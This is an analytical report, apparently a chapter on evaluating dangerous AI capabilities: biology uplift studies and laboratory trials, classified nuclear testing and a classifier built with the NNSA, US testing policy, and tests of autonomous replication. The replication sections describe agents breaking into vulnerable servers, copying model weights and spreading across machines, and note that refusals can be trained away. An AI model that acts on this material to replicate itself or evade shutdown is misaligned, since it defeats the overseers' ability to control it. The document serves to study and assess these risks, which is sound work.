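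Question sets are also a poor measure of whether a model can carry out a long task with tools. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that need both biology and software skills, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot in a real laboratory. Robots do some of the work that would otherwise need manual skill, so the need for tacit knowledge may offer less protection as laboratories automate, although someone still has to own the robot and keep it supplied.

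The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers typically write harder questions once a set no longer shows a difference between models. Each new set needs specialists, and as models outperform those specialists, it becomes harder to find people who can write questions that models get wrong.

### Expert red-teaming

A specialist who red-teams a model can follow up on its answers. They can press for the missing detail if an answer is vague, and will probably notice if one is confidently wrong. This can uncover an ability that nobody thought to write a question about.

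Red-teaming by experts is a poor way to measure uplift, however. Gupta and colleagues argue that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous ability exists but can't by itself establish whether a model helps non-experts in general more than public sources do. They point out that earlier expert assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic had no control groups and no statistical thresholds set in advance. An expert also asks better questions than a novice would and knows which answers to ignore, so a session may show how much the model would help a trained biologist rather than an amateur.

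### Uplift studies on paper tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, comparing those who had AI models with those who had only the internet. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

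Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Both the paper and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Their accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts. That comparison may overstate the novices' relative ability if they spent longer on each question than the experts were allowed.

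Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. People asked poor questions or didn't trust good answers, and both may change as they get used to the tools. Most participants (89.6%) showed no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

AI made no clear difference to novices' scores on one long virology task (53.4% with it, 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks was in finding the right source. However, the human participants' instructions for this task were missing a section, so the result is weak evidence.

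CSIS describes another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. Musheno stresses in the same piece that the study measured whether people could write a protocol, not whether they could produce anything.

Amazon's study was much larger, with 527 participants across all four CBRN domains. For chemistry and biology, each participant had taken at least one relevant course but hadn't completed a degree in the subject. One group wrote an attack plan with a search engine and revised it the next day with the model. Another used only the search engine, and a third used the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues could therefore measure the model's help with writing a plan separately from its help with improving one. They counted uplift as material only if some measure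 of quality showed a statistically significant rise of at least a tenth of its scale, for both new and revised plans.

By this rule, the model gave material uplift in the radiological domain, where Amazon added protections and retested before wider release, but not in chemistry or biology. Yet the expert graders rated the model's instructions as equal to or better than an expert's in 69% of the chemistry cases and 19% of the biology cases. A model can evidently give expert-level instructions without improving a novice's whole plan much more than a search engine would.

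This result may differ from the large effect that Zhang and colleagues found because the tasks were very different. Zhang's participants faced hard questions with definite answers that are rarely available online, while much of the information in a general plan is public. Amazon's rule is also strict, which reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the graders' estimates of success are informed guesses.

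### Laboratory trials

A laboratory trial uses harmless proxy tasks to test whether people can do the work and not merely describe it.

Hong and colleagues, most of them from the research organisation Active Site, ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

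The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together they approximate the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core series, and completing all three was the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

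#### Ethics and biosafety

A trial like this needs approval from an ethics board and from biosafety reviewers. The ethics board has to protect the participants, who must understand the risks and be free to leave without penalty. The biosafety reviewers have to check that the work is safe for everyone in the building and that the tasks aren't dangerous in combination. Hong and colleagues used an independent review board and an institutional biosafety committee for these reviews, and participants completed safety training before they started.

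Much of the trial's safety came from its design. The cells had tested free of human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the virus doesn't cause disease. The five tasks also used unrelated materials, so a participant who finished them all would not have the product of a complete workflow. An advisory board of experts in virology, biosecurity and national security authorised publication of the results after considering whether it was safe.

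The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, helped to pay for the trial and had one of its staff on that board. The funders had no authority over the trial's design. Advance registration and blind assessment also give some protection against bias in the companies' favor.

#### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who used the internet without AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). On individual tasks, the largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. That gap fell just short of statistical significance, but the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

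Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The data on partial progress suggest more strongly that AI helped, since the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

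The details help explain why the models didn't help more. They frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice couldn't tell. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones about as often. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to see someone do the work properly.

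The trial also showed that specialists had misjudged how hard some steps were. They had considered cell culture hard to learn without a mentor, but over half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. The Frontier Model Forum recommends uplift studies partly to check assumptions like these about bottlenecks.

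#### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large, but the completion rate was only 6.6%, so that number was too small.

Suppose AI truly doubled the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, and the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting it. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

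n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868] ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. The term in square brackets is the random variation in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the difference to be detected. The formula gives about 320 people per group, or 640 in all, roughly four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues tested for an effect in one direction only, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and lowers the number needed to about 250 per group.

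The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So it can't rule out that AI doubles the number of novices who get through the whole sequence, though it makes a tenfold increase very hard to believe.

### Do written scores overstate the risk?

Sceptics can point out that AI more than tripled the accuracy of Zhang's novices on written questions but had no detectable effect on whether Hong's novices finished their laboratory tasks, although the two groups used several of the same models. Hong and colleagues conclude that strong results on tests of knowledge may overstate how much a model helps with physical work. Even in their trial, the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some steps.

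The reasons for discounting a high VCT score apply mainly to novices. Someone who already has practical skills and a laboratory may lack the knowledge a written test measures, such as why an experiment keeps failing, and will be better than a novice at spotting the model's mistakes. For that person, a high score could be a fair guide to how much the model would help. The sceptics' case also relies on a trial that was too small to detect a doubling.

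Another complaint is that laboratory trials are out of date by the time they are published. Hong's participants used models from mid-2025, GPT-5 became available partway through the trial, and the paper appeared in February 2026. OpenAI has since released the Astra models, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer models and specialised software make fewer of the errors that hindered their participants.

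An old trial can still help readers interpret new scores, because it measured how far written and laboratory performance can diverge, and novices' manual skills don't improve with each new model. The size of the gap may well change, however. A model that watches through a camera and corrects someone's technique would provide some of the help that YouTube provided in 2025, and better models should make fewer of the errors with DNA sequences.

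Developers therefore have to make release decisions using written tests, which are fast but probably overstate the danger by an unknown amount, and laboratory trials, which are so slow that the models tested have already been replaced. A sensible compromise is to add precautionary safeguards when a model scores high on written tests, then use laboratory trials to learn whether those safeguards are stricter than necessary. Trials would also provide more information per participant if they counted the steps each person completed instead of only the few people who finish.

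### How chemistry differs

A small amount of a pathogen may be enough to cause great harm, because it can reproduce and spread from person to person. With a chemical agent, an attacker has to make and deliver all of the amount needed. Obtaining controlled ingredients, working safely at a larger scale and avoiding the police therefore matter more in a chemical attack, and a test of scientific knowledge covers only part of the problem.

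In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues found no improvement in the technical quality of the chemistry plans. But the model helped people improve the operational side of plans they had already written, by an amount close to the threshold for material uplift. A test with only science questions would have missed this improvement. To judge the operational side, the study used graders with experience of terrorism and law enforcement as well as chemists.

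There is less evidence on chemistry than on biology. Meta's assessment had a wide range of biology tests but only one set specific to chemistry, the 408 multiple-choice questions of WMDP-Chem, on which the four models scored between 64.6% and 76.5%. Those questions test knowledge, not the ability to fix a failed experiment. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues seems to have no counterpart in chemistry. Gupta and colleagues observe that the early controlled studies concentrated on biology. They also found that the model's effects differed so much between domains that each needs its own tests, so a reassuring result in biology should not be treated as a result for chemistry.

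### Specialised biological models

General-purpose chatbots might help someone make a biological weapon, and so might the narrow AI models that scientists use, for example, to design proteins or predict their structure. Writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Smith, Rose and colleagues argue in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)* that governments shouldn't rely on testing these narrow models directly.

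Biological AI models do such different things that they need different tests, run by different experts. A test of whether a protein-design model can produce new toxins would be no use for a model that assembles genomes. It is also hard to know which models to test, because universities and companies of all kinds build them. The amount of computing power used in training helps governments identify the most capable chatbots, but it is a poor guide for biological models because some of the leading ones need fairly little. A test can also be dangerous in itself if it requires someone to work out and write down a step towards a weapon.

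They recommend that experts first review the scientific literature and interview people in the field, which takes few enough resources to cover many kinds of tool. If an important question about a high-risk kind of tool remains unanswered, specialists could red-team that tool and then turn their findings into repeatable tests.

It seems sensible to start with published research, because a reviewer can learn a great deal from it. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used specialised models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 of them worked. From this, a reviewer can learn how capable the models are and how much expert labour they still required, without anyone designing a hazardous test. But the literature covers only what researchers chose to try and publish, so a reviewer may find little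 about a new tool.

Smith and colleagues point out that these tools require considerable technical skill. That has been a real barrier, but this part of the argument is becoming outdated. The agents in *ABC-Bench* already match human experts at work that combines biology with programming. If an agent can run a specialised model for someone who couldn't run it themselves, reviewing the model alone will underestimate the risk, and specialists will need to test the agent and the model together.

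## What changes when a test depends on classified knowledge, as nuclear tests do?

A company that wants to test a model's knowledge of virology can hire virologists to write the questions and the answer key. It can't do the same for the design of nuclear weapons, because US law keeps the most important details secret. The government has to do that part of the testing itself, and it publishes very little of what it finds.

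### Why a company can't write the answer key

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of secrets called Restricted Data. According to the US Energy Department's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information that the government has not declassified about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, about the production of "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and about the use of that material to produce energy.

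Most official secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data is secret from the start. Under the department's rules, in eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumed classified until the department's Director of Classification has reviewed it. This is known as the "born secret" doctrine.

The "born secret" doctrine can reach people who have never seen a secret document. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, which Howard Morland had written from interviews and public information. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had combined in public before, and the court temporarily blocked it.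 A language model also combines scattered facts, so Zhang and Henderson think its answers could count as Restricted Data even if all its sources were public.

"Born secret" overstates the law in some respects. If a private person produces information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and only in writing. It is not obvious how this rule fits with the presumption that new information is secret. The Department of Energy also can't classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be classified. The criminal penalties that Zhang and Henderson describe apply to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used to injure it.

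A correct answer from a model therefore doesn't automatically make its developer a criminal, but a company that set out to collect correct answers about bomb design would risk prosecution. The court in the *Progressive* case seems to have more or less assumed "reason to believe" once it accepted that the article could do harm.

Hiring a retired weapons designer to grade the answers wouldn't solve the problem. The rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of published information they suspect is restricted, because their comments could do further damage. The rule is about published material, but marking a model's answer correct would reveal the same information. Marking answers wrong is also risky, since someone who sees enough rejected answers can narrow down the right one.

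A company can still test a model's unclassified nuclear knowledge. By default, the rules treat basic physics, the ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium, and general descriptions of how factories produce nuclear material as unclassified, and they treat detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in production as secret. A company's question set can therefore show that a model knows a good deal of nuclear physics, but not whether it can supply the secret details. Those details would matter most to a state that already has the material and the engineers.

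The legal risk is greatest for models that anyone can download. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights might count as Restricted Data if users could extract nuclear secrets from them. If a model is behind a developer's filters, perhaps only its answers would count. A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, so it has good reason to want a government verdict before release. Zhang and Henderson point out that informal contacts may work for a few large companies, but smaller ones need a clear way to get a government test.

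### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The definition of Restricted Data covers atomic weapons and special nuclear material, so it leaves out most radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use. Private testers can therefore write and grade much more of a radiological test than of a nuclear one. Amazon's study of attack plans, for example, found meaningful uplift in the radiological domain.

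Obtaining radioactive material is one of the main obstacles for an attacker. A good test must therefore check whether the model helps someone obtain the material without being caught, and its graders need to know how the authorities license and guard such material. Some information about security weaknesses may also be secret under ordinary classification rules, so government testers can still contribute.

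### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

In a classified test, the company supplies the model, and staff with security clearances question it in a secure setting. The company receives a verdict or something it can use to protect the model, but not the classified information used to produce it.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

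The next stage produced a tool. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. The two sides built it in steps:

1. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
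2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, which avoided exposing either secrets or users' conversations. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the cycle.

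The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed concerning prompt, so the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed made up 3.8% of the whole test. This means about 73% of the prompts were concerning, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones if there were about 300 in all. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 80 tries is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

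Even a low false-alarm rate matters because harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones. In an invented example with 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 10 dangerous ones, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 100 false alarms alongside nine or ten real catches. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations as a group, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test queries from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

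These figures describe how well the classifier recognises a suspicious conversation. They don't show how much Claude could help someone build a weapon, which is what a dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to measure. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has said that Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon is security theatre. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot.

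Khlaaf's objection is strong if a model can only repeat what it has read, but weaker if it can work out restricted details by combining public ones, as the government said Morland had done. The NNSA's results might show how far Claude can do this, but they are secret. Even if Khlaaf is right, a classifier could still help Anthropic notice people trying to build a weapon.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar tools with the NNSA. CAISI's agreements with developers now also allow testing in classified settings. But this cooperation depends on good relations between developers and the government. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which bars defence contractors from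 using its technology, and that Anthropic sued. The NNSA belongs to a different department, but a developer that fell out with the government would have no private firm to turn to for the classified part of a nuclear test.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up a more formal process for classified testing, but only for cyberattacks. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, who must consult other officials, decides whether a model crosses that threshold.

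Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They can also choose those partners with the government. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

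An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware. Thirty days, the American maximum, contain about 21 working days, which is close to the minimum of 20 that the European Union's code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

The government arguably has stronger powers over nuclear information than the order gives it over hacking. Zhang and Henderson note that the Atomic Energy Act lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone about to break it, and lets the Energy Secretary demand evidence from a developer. Nobody has yet shown how a court would apply those powers to a model.

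The order creates no matching process for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wants the designation to take account of all these fields, so that the government doesn't miss a dangerous model that is mediocre at hacking. The gap may matter less for biology than it seems, because much biological testing needs no security clearance. But the order still gives developers no equivalent place to take a worrying biology result.

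A separate agreement partly covers biology and chemistry. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised internal controls, with outside audits, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord is also voluntary, and it relies on the companies' own controls rather than a government test.

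### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official said only that a meeting with industry would follow (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed that the tests are cybersecurity assessments.

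The White House's testing framework was still secret on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

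The White House appears not to have released the framework by early December 2026. On 3 December, officials met the accord's signatories and announced dates for its auditors and board committees. The summary in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) doesn't mention the framework.

### Should the tests be secret?

Keeping test questions secret has several benefits. The answers to nuclear questions would be a guide to building a weapon, and the questions alone could show an attacker which problems matter. Developers might also train a model on published questions, by accident or on purpose, which would make its score meaningless. Secret tests can also use what intelligence agencies know about real attackers.

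When a test is classified, outsiders can't find its mistakes. If the government picked the wrong bottleneck or set up the model badly, a dangerous model could pass and nobody outside would know. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself doesn't define "covered frontier model". It also warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

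Another objection is that the same official sets the standard and applies it. Mingyan Liu argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 9 October 2026) that giving both jobs to the director of the NSA leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors, with cleared agencies still making the final decision. She also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Critics such as Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worry about the current lack of criteria. Londoño told The Register that officials could use this power against companies in conflict with the administration.

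The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't rely on AI developers for money. But they depend on the government, and some work closely with the agencies whose tests they would be checking. They would probably catch technical errors, but might be slower to say that a sponsor's whole approach was wrong. An extra assessor would also need time, and the 30-day window leaves little to spare. Liu acknowledges a drawback but considers it manageable. Her proposal seems worth adopting, though the public would still have to take the assessors' word for the result.

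The case for secrecy is much stronger for nuclear tests than for cyber tests. UK AISI published how often the Astra models broke into its simulated network, how long the fastest attempt took and what had gone wrong with the setup, without publishing instructions for an attack. The American government could do something similar for its cyber tests. Even in the nuclear case, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates while the NNSA kept its classified information secret. A government that has to hide the questions and answers can usually still reveal which models it tested, how long it had to test them and who checked the test.

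## How can autonomous replication be tested without letting it happen?

Testers can find out whether a model knows how to grow a virus without growing one, but it is much harder to test autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) without causing it. If an agent raises money, rents a computer, copies itself there and keeps running after its developer tries to stop it, the experiment has caused the harm that testers were trying to foresee. More generally, Huang and colleagues point out that people can fully observe a loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to regain control.

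Even testing the steps separately affects outsiders. An agent that opened a real bank account under an invented name would deceive the bank and probably break the law. One that earned money online would deal with customers who hadn't agreed to be in an experiment. If an agent rents a computer through an account it opened itself, the tester may not be able to switch that computer off.

Testers therefore usually split ARA into component abilities and test each one in a simulation.

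### Testing the parts separately

In 2023, ARC Evals, a non-profit team that later became METR, set the pattern for later tests by giving simple agents 12 tasks related to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The agents, built on the language models of the time, completed only the easiest tasks. Those models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

UK AISI's RepliBench (2025) developed the idea into a set of 20 evaluations. They cover four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting the model up on a new computer, and keeping it there. In one task, the agent has to pass the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers, and in another it has to buy computing time from a cloud provider. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and the agents do them in controlled environments.

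Splitting replication into steps lets testers examine a late step even if the model fails an early one. For example, they can give the agent the login details an earlier step would have produced, then see whether it can set up a copy. They can also replace the most sensitive item, the model's own weights, with those of another model. But testers who set up each step cleanly learn little about whether an agent could get from one step to the next.

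### Scores on the parts

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results over time for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

UK AISI nevertheless considered these models unlikely to replicate under real conditions. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy of themselves on a new computer and keep their access to it. In a real attempt, an agent would also have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

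The original RepliBench results used a more generous measure, counting a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeded. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Whether ten attempts is a fair allowance depends on the step. An agent can retry a failed file transfer, but a bank may close an account after one failed identity check.

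RepliBench tells agents what to do, so it measures their capability rather than their tendency to replicate unprompted. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues note that UK AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at replication during its evaluations, even as scores rose.

### Have models already replicated themselves?

Several research teams have gone beyond separate components and claimed that models can replicate from start to finish. They mean different things by replication.

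*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) counts replication as successful when a running AI system creates a separate copy that works like the original and keeps running. The researchers told two models to do this and reported that both could. A follow-up by Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems ten times each. Eleven succeeded at least once, and the two best succeeded in 70% of attempts.

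Air and colleagues object that the agent in the 2025 study already had access to the computer it copied itself to. An escaped agent would first have to get access to a suitable machine, which is much of what makes replication difficult.

An experiment published by the research group Palisade in May 2026 included a break-in. The researchers gave the agent a single instruction to take control of a particular server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. They had built the server to be vulnerable. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions. The table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding those in which the model refused the task.

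| Model doing the work | Took full control of the server | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (downloadable) | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (downloadable) | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The Claude models were already good at breaking in, and most of their improvement over nine months came in the later stages. UK AISI had found in 2025 that these stages were the weak point. That weakness was reassuring, but it is disappearing, at least on easy targets.

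Claude installed a copy of Qwen because it can't access its own weights, which Anthropic holds. Its results therefore aren't self-replication in the strict sense. To replicate itself, Claude would have to steal or recreate its weights and find much more powerful hardware to run them on. The Qwen models did copy themselves. The larger one refused in 77 of 124 runs, which lowered its success rate over all runs to 7%. It makes sense to exclude refusals from a capability test, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing.

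Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of each server that an agent had set up, then used it as the starting point for many attempts on a new target. This let them study the second and third generations without waiting for a single run to reach them. The larger Qwen model produced a working copy in 9% of second-generation runs and 6% of third-generation runs, again without refusals.

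In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from one rented machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

The targets were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had a single, simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. Each also had the expensive graphics processors that a large model needs, and the researchers told the agent where to look. Air and colleagues didn't test whether the agent could find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, which they think would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

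Air and colleagues conclude that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". That is fair if replication means making a working copy on a weakly protected machine. But ARA also includes obtaining resources and surviving attempts to shut the system down. In this experiment, the agent didn't have to pay for anything, and no defender tried to stop it. The result is therefore compatible with UK AISI's view that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, although that view is now a year old. The Astra models' success against UK AISI's simulated company network suggests that newer models may find it easier to break in than those in the table.

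### Why component scores don't give a forecast

A score for each component seems to invite a simple calculation. Take four components and give each a success rate of 60%, about the level of the best models in UK AISI's 2025 results. If success on each component is independent of success on the others, the chance of completing all four in one attempt is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

An agent could try more than once. If it makes 20 attempts and these are independent too, the chance that at least one succeeds is

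1 − (1 − 0.13)²⁰ ≈ 0.94, or 94%.

The same test scores can therefore make replication look unlikely or almost certain, depending on the number of attempts. Neither figure is a forecast, because both independence assumptions are unrealistic.

The components draw on many of the same skills, such as working with an unfamiliar computer and recovering from errors. If the same runs succeeded on every component, the chance of completing all four would be 60%. But each component fails 40% of the time, so the failures could also be spread so that every run fails at least one component, and the chance would be zero. Four scores of 60% are therefore compatible with any overall chance from 0 to 60%.

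Air and colleagues' results show that success at individual stages of replication can be misleading. GPT-5 got into the target server in 45 of the 47 runs in which it didn't refuse, but never produced a working copy. Averaging its results over all the stages would still have given it a respectable score. The larger Qwen model often failed between stages. After taking control of the server, it was supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, but that agent found the model's files in only 12 of 30 cases. Separate tests, each with a clean start, could miss this kind of failure.

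Success rates can be multiplied correctly only if each rate is calculated from the runs that completed the previous stage. For the larger Qwen model, the rates calculated this way multiply to 9 successes in 47 runs, because each stage's successes are the next stage's attempts. But researchers can get these rates only by running the whole chain, which the component method is designed to avoid.

Repeated attempts are not independent either. If a cloud provider's identity check always stops a model, the twentieth attempt will fail like the first. A provider that catches one attempt may also recognise the next. But an agent that learns from its failures might do better each time.

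The result also depends heavily on how realistic the tests are. If real conditions halved each component's success rate to 30%, the chance of completing all four in one attempt would fall from 13% to 0.8%, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would fall from 94% to 15%. UK AISI describes its tasks as simplified, but nobody knows how much lower the real rates would be.

Even a successful copy might not lead to uncontrolled spread. The number of copies keeps growing only if each one produces, on average, more than one further copy before someone shuts it down. At the 9% success rate of Air's second generation, each copy would need more than 11 attempts to do that. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make many attempts in a day if it could find enough targets.

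Huang and colleagues used component scores more cautiously in a framework published in November 2026. They split self-replication into 35 test items, covering tasks such as finding an agent's files, moving them between machines and starting the copy, and combined the success rates into one score. To measure autonomy, they averaged that score with one for long software tasks. They then averaged autonomy with cyber and CBRN ability, and multiplied the result by scores for harmful motives and for evading monitoring.

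Self-replication therefore makes up only a sixth of the capability score. A model that failed every replication item could still score up to 0.83 out of 1 for capability. The 13 models' overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These scores help rank the models but are not probabilities of losing control. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the three factors doesn't establish how they interact.

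The models' scores on CBRN tasks were fairly similar, from 0.58 to 0.74, but their scores for autonomy and cyberattack varied much more. This finding does support testing replication directly, because a developer can't safely assume that two models with similar knowledge are equally able to carry out a long chain of actions.

### The expertise a replication test needs

Few AI companies need a virologist for their ordinary business, but all of them need people who can set up and protect large computer systems. Much of the expertise for a replication test is therefore already in-house. The work calls for four kinds of specialist:

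- Security engineers build the targets, judge how realistic the defences are and keep the agent inside the test.
- Cloud engineers know what it takes to run a large model on a new machine, and which signs of it a provider would notice.
- Fraud specialists know how banks and cloud companies check customers' identities, and can build a convincing imitation.
- Elicitation specialists build the software around the model and work out whether a failure is due to the model or the setup.

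AI companies are likely to be weakest at testing for fraud. They have experience of fake accounts on their own services, but banks know more about their own checks and have good reason to keep the details private. An AI company that builds its own imitation bank may make it too easy to fool, or so obviously fake that the model detects the test.

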